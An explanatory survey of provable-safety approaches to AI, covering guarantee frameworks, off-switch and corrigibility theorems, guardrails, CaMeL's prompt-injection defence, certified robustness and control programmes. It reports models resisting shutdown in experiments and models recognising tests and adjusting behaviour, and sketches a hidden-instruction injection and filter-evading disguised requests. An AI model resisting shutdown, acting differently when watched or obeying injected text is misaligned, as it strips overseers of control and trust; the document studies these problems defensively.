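Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam whose reservoir has room for another 10 million cubic metres of water. Nobody can predict the inflow exactly, so the world model assumes only that it never exceeds 500 cubic metres per second. The system proposes to release at least 400. At worst, the reservoir then gains 100 cubic metres per second, and over the 86,400 seconds in a day it gains

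100 × 86,400 = 8,640,000 cubic metres

The dam therefore cannot overflow within 24 hours if the inflow assumption is right. The system has to submit a new plan with a new proof before the day ends.

The framework grades each component by how much assurance it gives. The lowest grade for world models is having no explicit model. The next is a simulator that a neural network has learned and nobody can inspect, followed by models that human experts have audited, and then models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ordinary tests, through estimates that become reliable only with unlimited computing time, to a proven limit on the probability of harm. "Guaranteed safe" can therefore describe very different evidence. A flawless proof about an uninspected simulator may give less assurance than a rough calculation with a model that hydrologists have checked.

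Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers rely too much on evaluations. Testers can find examples of unsafe behaviour for developers to fix, but they cannot try every input or situation a system will meet after release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that systems above some level of risk are safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because nuclear regulators ask for tests as well as analysis, and NuScale's analysis missed the boron problem.

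The framework also allows for monitoring after release. If the inflow to the dam rose to 600 cubic metres per second, the reservoir would fill in 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. If a monitor detected the change, there would be plenty of time to switch to a more cautious plan. Monitoring would be much less useful against a failure that takes a second.

### Proof as the only path

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. It adds that a cheap, simple machine can check the system's proofs. The paper proposes hardware that would run a program only if it came with a proof that the program follows agreed rules. Drones would not fly without such a proof, and factories would not sell graphics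 chips without provable safety checks. Society would choose the rules, but enforcement would be "fully automated".

This comes close to the strongest kind of safety-by-construction claim, because it leaves little for outside testers to do. But "provably impossible" means impossible within the model. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so a system that lets the thief in still meets the specification. They also compared their scheme to the approval of new drugs, but drug companies establish safety largely through trials on people, not by deduction.

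Their other main argument is that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit the flaws in anything that lacks a proof. This prediction has held up well, since AI systems have now found faults in Lean's runtime, Rust's core libraries and HAWK. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not imply that a system with a proof is safe.

### What the critics object to

The critic Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. One analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

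Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, replied that a world model need not be exact. It must include everything that can happen, but it may also include much that cannot. The dam's inflow limit is a model of this kind, and it is useful even though it does not predict the weather. This is a good answer to the claim that guarantees require a perfect simulation. However, someone still has to take measurements to find out whether the inflow can exceed 500 cubic metres per second.

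DNA synthesis machines became the main test case, because a terrorist could use one to make a virus. Dickson pointed out that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software testing tool, said the proposal asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

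Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never wanted a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make any others. This proposal is far more realistic, but the critics' bolder reading has a basis in the 2023 paper, which describes AI systems that would refuse to synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". With a list, most of the evidence about safety has to come from the board's biologists.

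Ammann defended an intermediate position. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, a machine could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The machine would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for the sake of safety. But the guarantee would cover only infection of people, so a sequence for a poison or a crop disease could still pass the check.

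Hatfield-Dodds also objected that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro explained that the network can stay a black box, but it has to produce a simple program or plan together with a proof. If it can't, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another participant replied that this rule would make AI systems cripplingly uncompetitive if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

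Tegmark (2025), in a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, gave some evidence that the approach can work for software. AI systems wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those numbers are already old, and AI agents have since completed the much harder proofs about Signal's machine code. But many jobs, such as answering a customer's complaint, have no formal specification, so there is no theorem to prove.

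Hatfield-Dodds doubted that restricting AI to such tools would last, because a simple loop could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is best and carrying out the answer. Omohundro's answer is to have secure hardware check each action. That would stop the loop from doing anything forbidden, but only on machines with that hardware.

Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs long before it could help with models of physics and biology. Ammann replied that AI assistants could draft the models for experts to audit. AI has done better at proofs in 2026 than most critics expected, but the studies of AI-written specifications found many errors, so the audit would have to be thorough. Dickson also asked how buyers would know that the machine they are buying is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggested cryptographic signatures, and conceded that people would still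 need to trust the hardware.

The two sides are closer on Guaranteed Safe AI than on the "only path" claim. Ammann does not recommend the framework for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. It suits fields with good scientific models, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and AI systems that can't discover new physics. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several. The two sides still disagree mainly about how many of the dangerous uses of AI fall within those fields.

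### A bet on an unpickable lock

One of the projects in *Provably Safe AI* was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds considered this a good test of the whole approach. He bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, while Omohundro declined to bet.

Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a verified lock design and made at least three working copies. If someone has, experts with access to the design get until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. The co-author wins if the experts make a credible attempt and fail.

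At these odds, the co-author breaks even with a 9% chance of winning (1,000 / 11,000). The co-author later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The bet was still open in July 2026. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be evidence that the field moves slowly, but not that such a lock is impossible.

### The off-switch game

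Another group of theorems concerns an AI agent's incentives, including whether it would let people switch it off. Stuart Russell, who helped prove the best-known of these theorems, often gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off. An agent with almost any goal has the same reason to protect itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that is designed to benefit a human but has incomplete information about what the human values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off.

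Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which. The robot's options are then worth

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

According to the theorem, if the human always makes the right choice, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Nobody has to program the robot to obey, because the human's decision gives it useful information.

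The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

Waiting for the human beats switching off as long as the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate. The robot then waits only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this reasonable in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

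*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. The toddler example also points to a problem with relying on this incentive. As AI systems become more capable, they may regard adults as people regard toddlers, and their reason to wait would weaken as the off switch became more important.

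### When the robot misunderstands human values

The robot in the example had an accurate list of what its action might be worth. Suppose a programmer makes a sign error, so that the robot reads the −20 as +20. It now believes that the action is worth +10 or +20, and that acting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14

The robot expects that a sensible human would never object, so it values waiting at 14, the same as acting, and has no incentive to wait. If it allows for a 1% chance that the human presses the switch by mistake, it values waiting at only 13.86 and acts, even though the true value of acting is −2.

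*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a similar error to show how the theorem can fail. In its game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 as +54. The human can order a shutdown partway through, but the faulty robot treats the order as a mistake and ignores it, because it values both 2 and 54 above the 0 it assigns to shutting down. The −50 outcome then occurs 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases together.

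Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders helps, because the human can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the order takes effect, it will, and the loss returns. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly. A reward equal to what the robot expected to lose worked only if avoiding the button carried a penalty. If avoiding the button earned even a tiny reward, the robot avoided it.

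A supporter of the off-switch game could reply that the designer should make the robot doubt its own list of values, but this works only if the robot doubts the value that is actually wrong. In the example, it is enough for the robot to give a 5% chance that the +20 is really −20. Acting is then worth 13.2 and waiting for a reliable human is worth 13.6, so the robot waits. Carey argues that designers would have to include uncertainty about everything that could matter, which no computer can handle exactly. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on a faultless model of human values. Relying on the module would make the trusted base much smaller.

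### Ranked goals

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins by proving that no single reward can make a patient agent that maximises its total reward corrigible (willing to accept correction and shutdown) in every environment where it can tamper with that reward. The proof assumes that tampering makes every later step give more than twice as much reward as the best ordinary step, so the agent will tamper. If shutdown gives no reward, the agent will also avoid shutdown whenever it expects some reward from continuing. It therefore cannot meet all five standard requirements for corrigibility in every such environment. The result does not cover every possible design, because an agent that judged the future by its present goals could still refuse to tamper.

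Nayebi's solution keeps five scores separate and ranks them in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. The safety scores have such large weights that no task can outweigh them. For example, if obeying scores one point more than disobeying, and that point is worth 100 while a task is worth at most 10, no task can justify disobedience.

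The main theorem is that an agent with accurate scores is corrigible, even when it acts over many steps and creates other agents. If the agent has learned the scores with small average errors and plans almost perfectly, the probability of a safety violation stays below a calculated limit.

The weakest assumption is that errors stay small once the agent starts looking for good actions. An average squared error of 0.01 could mean that the score is off by a full point on one input in a hundred. An agent that searches thousands of plans for the highest total may well find those inputs, and the large weight on obedience then multiplies the error by 100. Ranking the goals stops the agent from deliberately trading safety for profit, but it doesn't help if the agent misjudges what counts as obedience.

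In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Holtman proved that the layer works in many "non-hostile universes", but warned that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent prefers more success to less when comparing runs of the same length. It has no preference between a short run and a long run, however successful each is. The table gives an agent's earnings in a simple case.

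| | Shut down after one day | Runs for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the off switch alone | 4 | 10 |
| Blocks the off switch | 3 | 9 |

Blocking the off switch lowers the agent's earnings by 1 but raises the chance of a two-day run from 50% to 99%. An ordinary agent blocks the switch because it expects to earn 8.94 by doing so and 7 otherwise. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same run length. Blocking earns less whether the run lasts one day or two, so this agent leaves the switch alone. Thornley proved that agents with such preferences, if they also meet some other conditions, ignore any change in the probability of running for longer.

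A traditional objection is that people can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent might swap a two-day run worth 10 for a one-day run worth 4, since it prefers neither, and then swap that for a two-day run worth 9, which is worth 1 less than the run it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing any worse run of the same length, so the objection does not seem decisive.

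A more serious weakness is the assumption that resisting shutdown always reduces the agent's payoff. Thornley thinks this is realistic because resistance takes time and resources. But suppose blocking the switch earned the agent 1, perhaps because it could use the parts for something else. The second row would then be 5 and 11, and the agent would block the switch, as Carey's robot did when avoiding the button brought a tiny reward. The theorem also assumes the agent already has these preferences, so only experiments can establish whether training produces them.

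### A cautious limit on harm

Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals that would develop theories about the world and answer questions with honest probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI agent by estimating the risk that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues proved limits on the risk that such a guardrail could miss. They assumed that the true theory is among those the system considers and that it starts with some probability above zero. The system updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Bad luck can make the true theory look wrong for a while, but for any fraction d, the chance that its probability ever falls below d times its starting value is at most d.

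For example, suppose the true theory starts at 10% and d is 0.05. With a probability of at least 95%, the true theory then never falls below 0.5%. A cautious guardrail can ignore every theory below 0.5% and use the highest risk that any remaining theory gives. Imagine three theories about an action:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
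| B | 9.7% | 2% |
| C | 0.3% | 50% |

The average risk is about 0.43%. The guardrail excludes C and uses B's 2%, so with a risk limit of 1%, it blocks an action that it would allow if it used the average.

The weakest assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a reasonable starting probability. If it starts at one in a billion, the cutoff falls to 5 × 10^-11, and the guardrail might block almost everything because so many far-fetched theories would stay above that cutoff. If the true theory is missing, there is no guarantee. Real systems would also have to approximate the probabilities, because calculating them exactly over so many theories is not feasible. Bengio and colleagues described how to turn the mathematics into a practical guardrail as an open problem.

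Risk also accumulates with repeated use, so an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 1% risk, will almost certainly cause harm. Hatfield-Dodds's objection to tools also applies to a Scientist AI, because anyone who can question it freely could put it in the same kind of loop.

### Impossibility results

Some researchers have tried to prove that such guarantees cannot exist. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argued that even if someone could build a safe advanced AI system, nobody could prove it was safe. The argument relied partly on the intuition that nobody can prove anything interesting about extremely complex systems. The proofs about Signal and 123 open-source libraries have weakened that intuition for ordinary code, but not for neural networks.

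Gabriel Melo and colleagues claimed more precisely in 2025 that no procedure can determine, for every possible AI program, whether its behaviour is aligned, meaning that it meets a given standard of good behaviour. This follows from Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of harmful programs. For any harmless program Q, they could write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when Q stops, so they could use the detector to solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

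The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. A program that only prints "hello" provably never deletes files. A checker can also reject every program it can't prove safe, including some safe ones, as Rust's compiler does with memory errors. The theorem also doesn't explain why large AI models are hard to verify. A chatbot limited to 1,000 words always stops, so someone could in principle examine every possible reply. The difficulty is that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows about 10^5,000 replies, which is far too many to examine.

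Nayebi reached a similar result for agents that an attacker has modified. No procedure can determine in every case whether such an agent will ever stop being corrigible, but a checker can efficiently certify safety over a limited number of steps. In other work from 2025, Nayebi showed that getting agents to agree on a set of goals becomes impractical when there are very many goals or agents. This supports specifying a few safety goals, as the ranked design does, instead of all human values.

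Also in 2025, Sarah Ball and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter with much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful request. An attacker can disguise the request as a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. A filter could still block anything it can't interpret, but it would also reject some innocent requests. Requiring an AI system to prove that an action is safe works in much the same way, because the system has to do the hard work of finding the proof.

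Melo and colleagues infer from undecidability that developers should build alignment into an AI system's architecture instead of trying to impose it on a finished model. They point out that developers could assemble infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. The theorem doesn't strictly require any of this, since a developer might still prove something about one finished model. But the advice is sensible because programs written with a proof in mind are usually much easier to verify.

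The difficult part is finding operations that stay safe when combined. An office assistant may need permission to read private files and permission to send email. Each is acceptable separately, but together they let the assistant send a private file to a stranger. Requiring the assistant to stop eventually would not prevent this, because it could send the file first.

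## Experiments on AI systems described as safe by design

An AI office assistant that can read private files and send email is an obvious target for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or a message, and the assistant reads and obeys them. The attack works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text.

### Separating instructions from data

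CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text by design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a planning model writes a short program that fixes which tools the assistant will use and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot change the program.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The planning model receives only this request and writes three steps: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay. The quarantined model reads the invoice and fills in the two values. If the invoice also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox, the inbox is not forwarded, because the program has no step for forwarding.

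An attacker could still change the account number. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's defence against this. The software that runs the program gives each value labels for its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against security policies before it uses a tool. One policy might block payments to any account number that came from an email.

Researchers test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is much more secure there than methods that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. In newer results from *AutoDojo* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence completed 63% of ordinary tasks, and half of the benchmark's fixed attacks on it succeeded. Across nine pairings of a model with CaMeL or DRIFT, another defence, at most 6.4% of those attacks succeeded, but the models completed between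 26% and 67% of ordinary tasks.

That range mixes two defences and several models, so it does not measure how much useful work is lost to CaMeL alone. The low end still suggests that some users would lose a lot. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. This is plausible, because the planning model has to write its program before anyone has read the data.

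CaMeL's specification covers what the assistant does, but not what it tells the user. If the user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a hostile review can still make the summary false, because there is no payment or email for a policy to block. The protection also depends on which policies have been written, and without one covering account numbers, a payment meant for a plumber can go to a thief.

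### Certificates against small changes

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An attacker can often make one mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the picture so slightly that people don't notice. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee against such changes. The program makes thousands of copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. That answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

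R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts this share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so

R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier whose answer flips at a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 0.64. The attacker has to move the picture that far before half the copies cross.

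The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so an attacker who stays within 0.64 and changes them all equally can change each by about 0.012, or three steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels and changes each value there by 0.5 measures 0.5 × √75 ≈ 4.3, nearly seven times the radius. The certificate therefore does not cover stickers, and it doesn't cover fog or a tilted camera either. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer was wrong.

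Larger radii are much harder to certify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares older methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and measures an attack by adding up the changes to all the values in a picture. A method from 2020 guaranteed the right answer for 69.8% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 29.2% at a radius of 3. An attacker could reach the larger radius by changing three of a picture's 3,072 values from zero to full. The paper's own method certifies more pictures than standard smoothing and runs almost ten times faster.

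The program estimates p from a sample, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts this chance below 0.1% for typical methods and considers even that unacceptable where security is critical. It also objects that smoothing has to run the classifier thousands of times for each picture. The objection about computation is convincing, but the one about certainty seems too strict, since an attacker with a sticker is probably a bigger danger than a certificate that fails one time in a thousand.

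*LipNeXt* prefers deterministic certificates, which need no sampling. But deterministic verifiers can suffer from rounding errors. Computers usually store about 16 digits of a number, so they calculate

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can get a different result from the network it checks, because the running network rounds its calculations. The verifier then proves a theorem about a slightly different network from the one that runs, and an attacker may be able to exploit the difference. Such errors have made some neural-network verifiers unsound, meaning that they can certify a network that is not robust. A verifier can close this gap in the checker by allowing for rounding at every step.

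Attacks are a useful check on a certificate. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes attacks on a smoothed program that detects network intrusions. In every comparison, the program withstood a larger share of attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper rightly calls this a consistency check, not a replacement for the guarantee. The margin is less impressive than it looks because the researchers designed the attacks against a different model and counted only inputs that the program had already classified correctly.

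### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Kletz advised keeping less of a dangerous liquid, and the AI counterpart is keeping dangerous text out of the training data. An attacker can't extract knowledge of how to do something harmful from a model that never learned it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed the 8–9% of training documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. They then asked the models about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioterrorist would need.

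The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities showed no noticeable loss. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable test. A program that always picked the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original set, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded items that other models could answer without reading the question.

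They then tried to teach the filtered models what the filter had removed, using about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The models remained resistant to this training, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics it has already learned. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models.

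This is strong evidence that ignorance withstands attack longer than a trained refusal does. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could use far more computing, so the result does not show how much the ignorance can withstand.

The main weakness appeared when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right text may not gain much from a model that repeats it. That is a fair reply for a small model, but a more capable model could also explain the text and combine it with other sources.

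The experiment also left open whether filtering works for the largest models. A frontier model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data. The questions tested factual knowledge, so the scores don't measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

### Agents trained not to care how long they run

Thornley's theorem concerns agents that have no preference between a short run and a long one. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train such agents. In their experiments, an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins before it shuts down, and can press a button to delay the shutdown.

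The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward depends on how often it has already chosen the same run length. Cullen and colleagues take the value of the coins as a fraction of the best possible for that length, then multiply it by

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where a is the number of times the agent has chosen this length before, i is the number of the round, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long run in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent cannot remember what it chose, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can in that time.

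Cullen and colleagues tested the agents on 200 grid layouts they had not seen in training. Agents trained with two different methods collected about 75% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, 11% and 18% more than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The two methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 is an even split between two lengths and 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. A language model that chose from written options did better, with the maximum score for collecting coins and 0.96 for randomness.

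By this measure, a perfect agent delays its shutdown half the time, which most people would not call safe. A more useful prediction of the theory is that such an agent will not give up anything to influence when it shuts down. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post by the same team, reports a test of this prediction on two language models. Training roughly halved the average probability that a model would make such a sacrifice. Qwen's average fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

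An agent with exactly the right preferences would never pay, so the training only roughly approximated those preferences. But the share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. A model that always gave its most likely answer would therefore hardly ever pay. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested larger and more realistic environments, where an agent would have many more ways to affect its shutdown.

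In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents that pick a run length at random give up too much. In one of the written tasks, the model can collect a coin worth 2 at once or press the button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent gets 4, while an agent that picks a length at random gets 3 on average. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because each run is scored only against the best run of the same length. If the later coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

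Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often ordinary models resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of trials. When they were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

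Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining to them how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence of catastrophic danger, because it used a single task in which nothing serious was at stake. That seems right, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Giving an instruction also takes much less work than developing a new kind of training. But an instruction only helps if the model follows it, and Thornley's design is meant for agents that might not.

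### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed system without goals, gets a safety property from how developers train it. Training must not reward a prediction for what happens after people see it. The developers also label the data to distinguish "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. They limit the probability by taking the share of dangerous systems, before training, among those that predict about equally well, and multiplying it by the most that training could increase that share. As an illustration, if the share were one in a trillion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous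 result would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both factors to be small, but a developer would need evidence about a real training process before relying on that expectation.

Their argument leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the safety of agents built on top of the system. They describe what the labelling process must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm. They also concede that the formal version of the training requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", so an outside evaluator would have to examine the training itself.

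In July 2026, LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). That work could show whether a system trained this way predicts well enough to be useful, and whether it recognises harmful actions its designers did not anticipate.

### Planners with built-in limits

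Other developers base their safety claims on a system's architecture. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs works on world models, which predict the effects of actions. Verses works on active inference, in which a system acts to bring what it observes closer to what it expects. Supporters of both approaches argue that such systems are controllable by design, because people can state objectives and limits explicitly instead of hoping that a model has learned them in training.

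An explicit safety limit is easier to inspect than billions of weights, but a planner applies it to predicted outcomes, so the limit is only as reliable as the predictions. Suppose 10,000 of the plans it considers would break the limit, and the world model correctly identifies 99.9% of them. The planner would still treat ten dangerous plans as safe, and if breaking the limit makes a plan score higher, it may well choose one of them.

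The best test of controllability would be to count how often a system described as safe by design breaks its limits in the real world while searching hard for plans that score well on its objective. Scores for predicting video or winning games measure ability rather than controllability.

Simulation can't fully replace real trials. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that simulations may understate the risk because the simulated machine and surroundings differ from the real ones. They also consider it impractical to prove that a self-driving car or household robot is safe in every situation, and would rather prove that its failure rate is below a set threshold. For robots that handle objects, they mention a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 realistic trials without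 a failure, which a warehouse could manage.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The largest attempt to put the Guaranteed Safe AI framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple, who set it up, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical settings while a "gatekeeper" checked its actions against mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was supposed to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

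The programme has since cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple's prediction has held up well. Within about a year, Claude had written the proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

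The other change was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, as Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wants it to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. This is a sensible place to start because formal methods already have a good record there. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

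This change of direction means that the programme will first produce evidence about verified software, which is easier to specify than the behaviour of an AI system that runs a power grid. Energy, transport and medical devices are planned for later, but the programme is due to end in 2027. The change is not evidence that gatekeepers fail, but the framework's main claim about physical systems will remain largely untested until someone runs an AI system in one of these areas behind a gatekeeper.

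### When a model recognises a test

Critics of these designs can fairly ask for more behavioural tests, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which AI models detected that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests say anything about its behaviour when it believes that the situation is real. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is therefore not 3/n but

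3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests (r = 0.9), the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 10%, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Testers also have trouble measuring r, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would help, but a more capable model may be better at spotting what is artificial about them.

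Some built-in protections do not depend on whether the model recognises a test. CaMeL's software blocks a forbidden payment in either case, if the policy covers it. A model that has never learned a fact cannot hide it during an evaluation and reveal it later. Testers can therefore learn more by examining CaMeL's policies, or by giving a model trained on filtered data the text that was removed, than by asking either system thousands of ordinary questions.

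## What certifiers and outside evaluators require after a design argument

Aviation regulators, security certifiers and standards agencies accept design evidence in place of some tests, but they still want tests of the finished product and a check of the work by someone other than its author.

### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the standard that American and European regulators accept for software on civil aircraft. It sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure could be. At Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, a developer must meet 71 objectives. For 30 of them, someone who didn't do the work has to check it.

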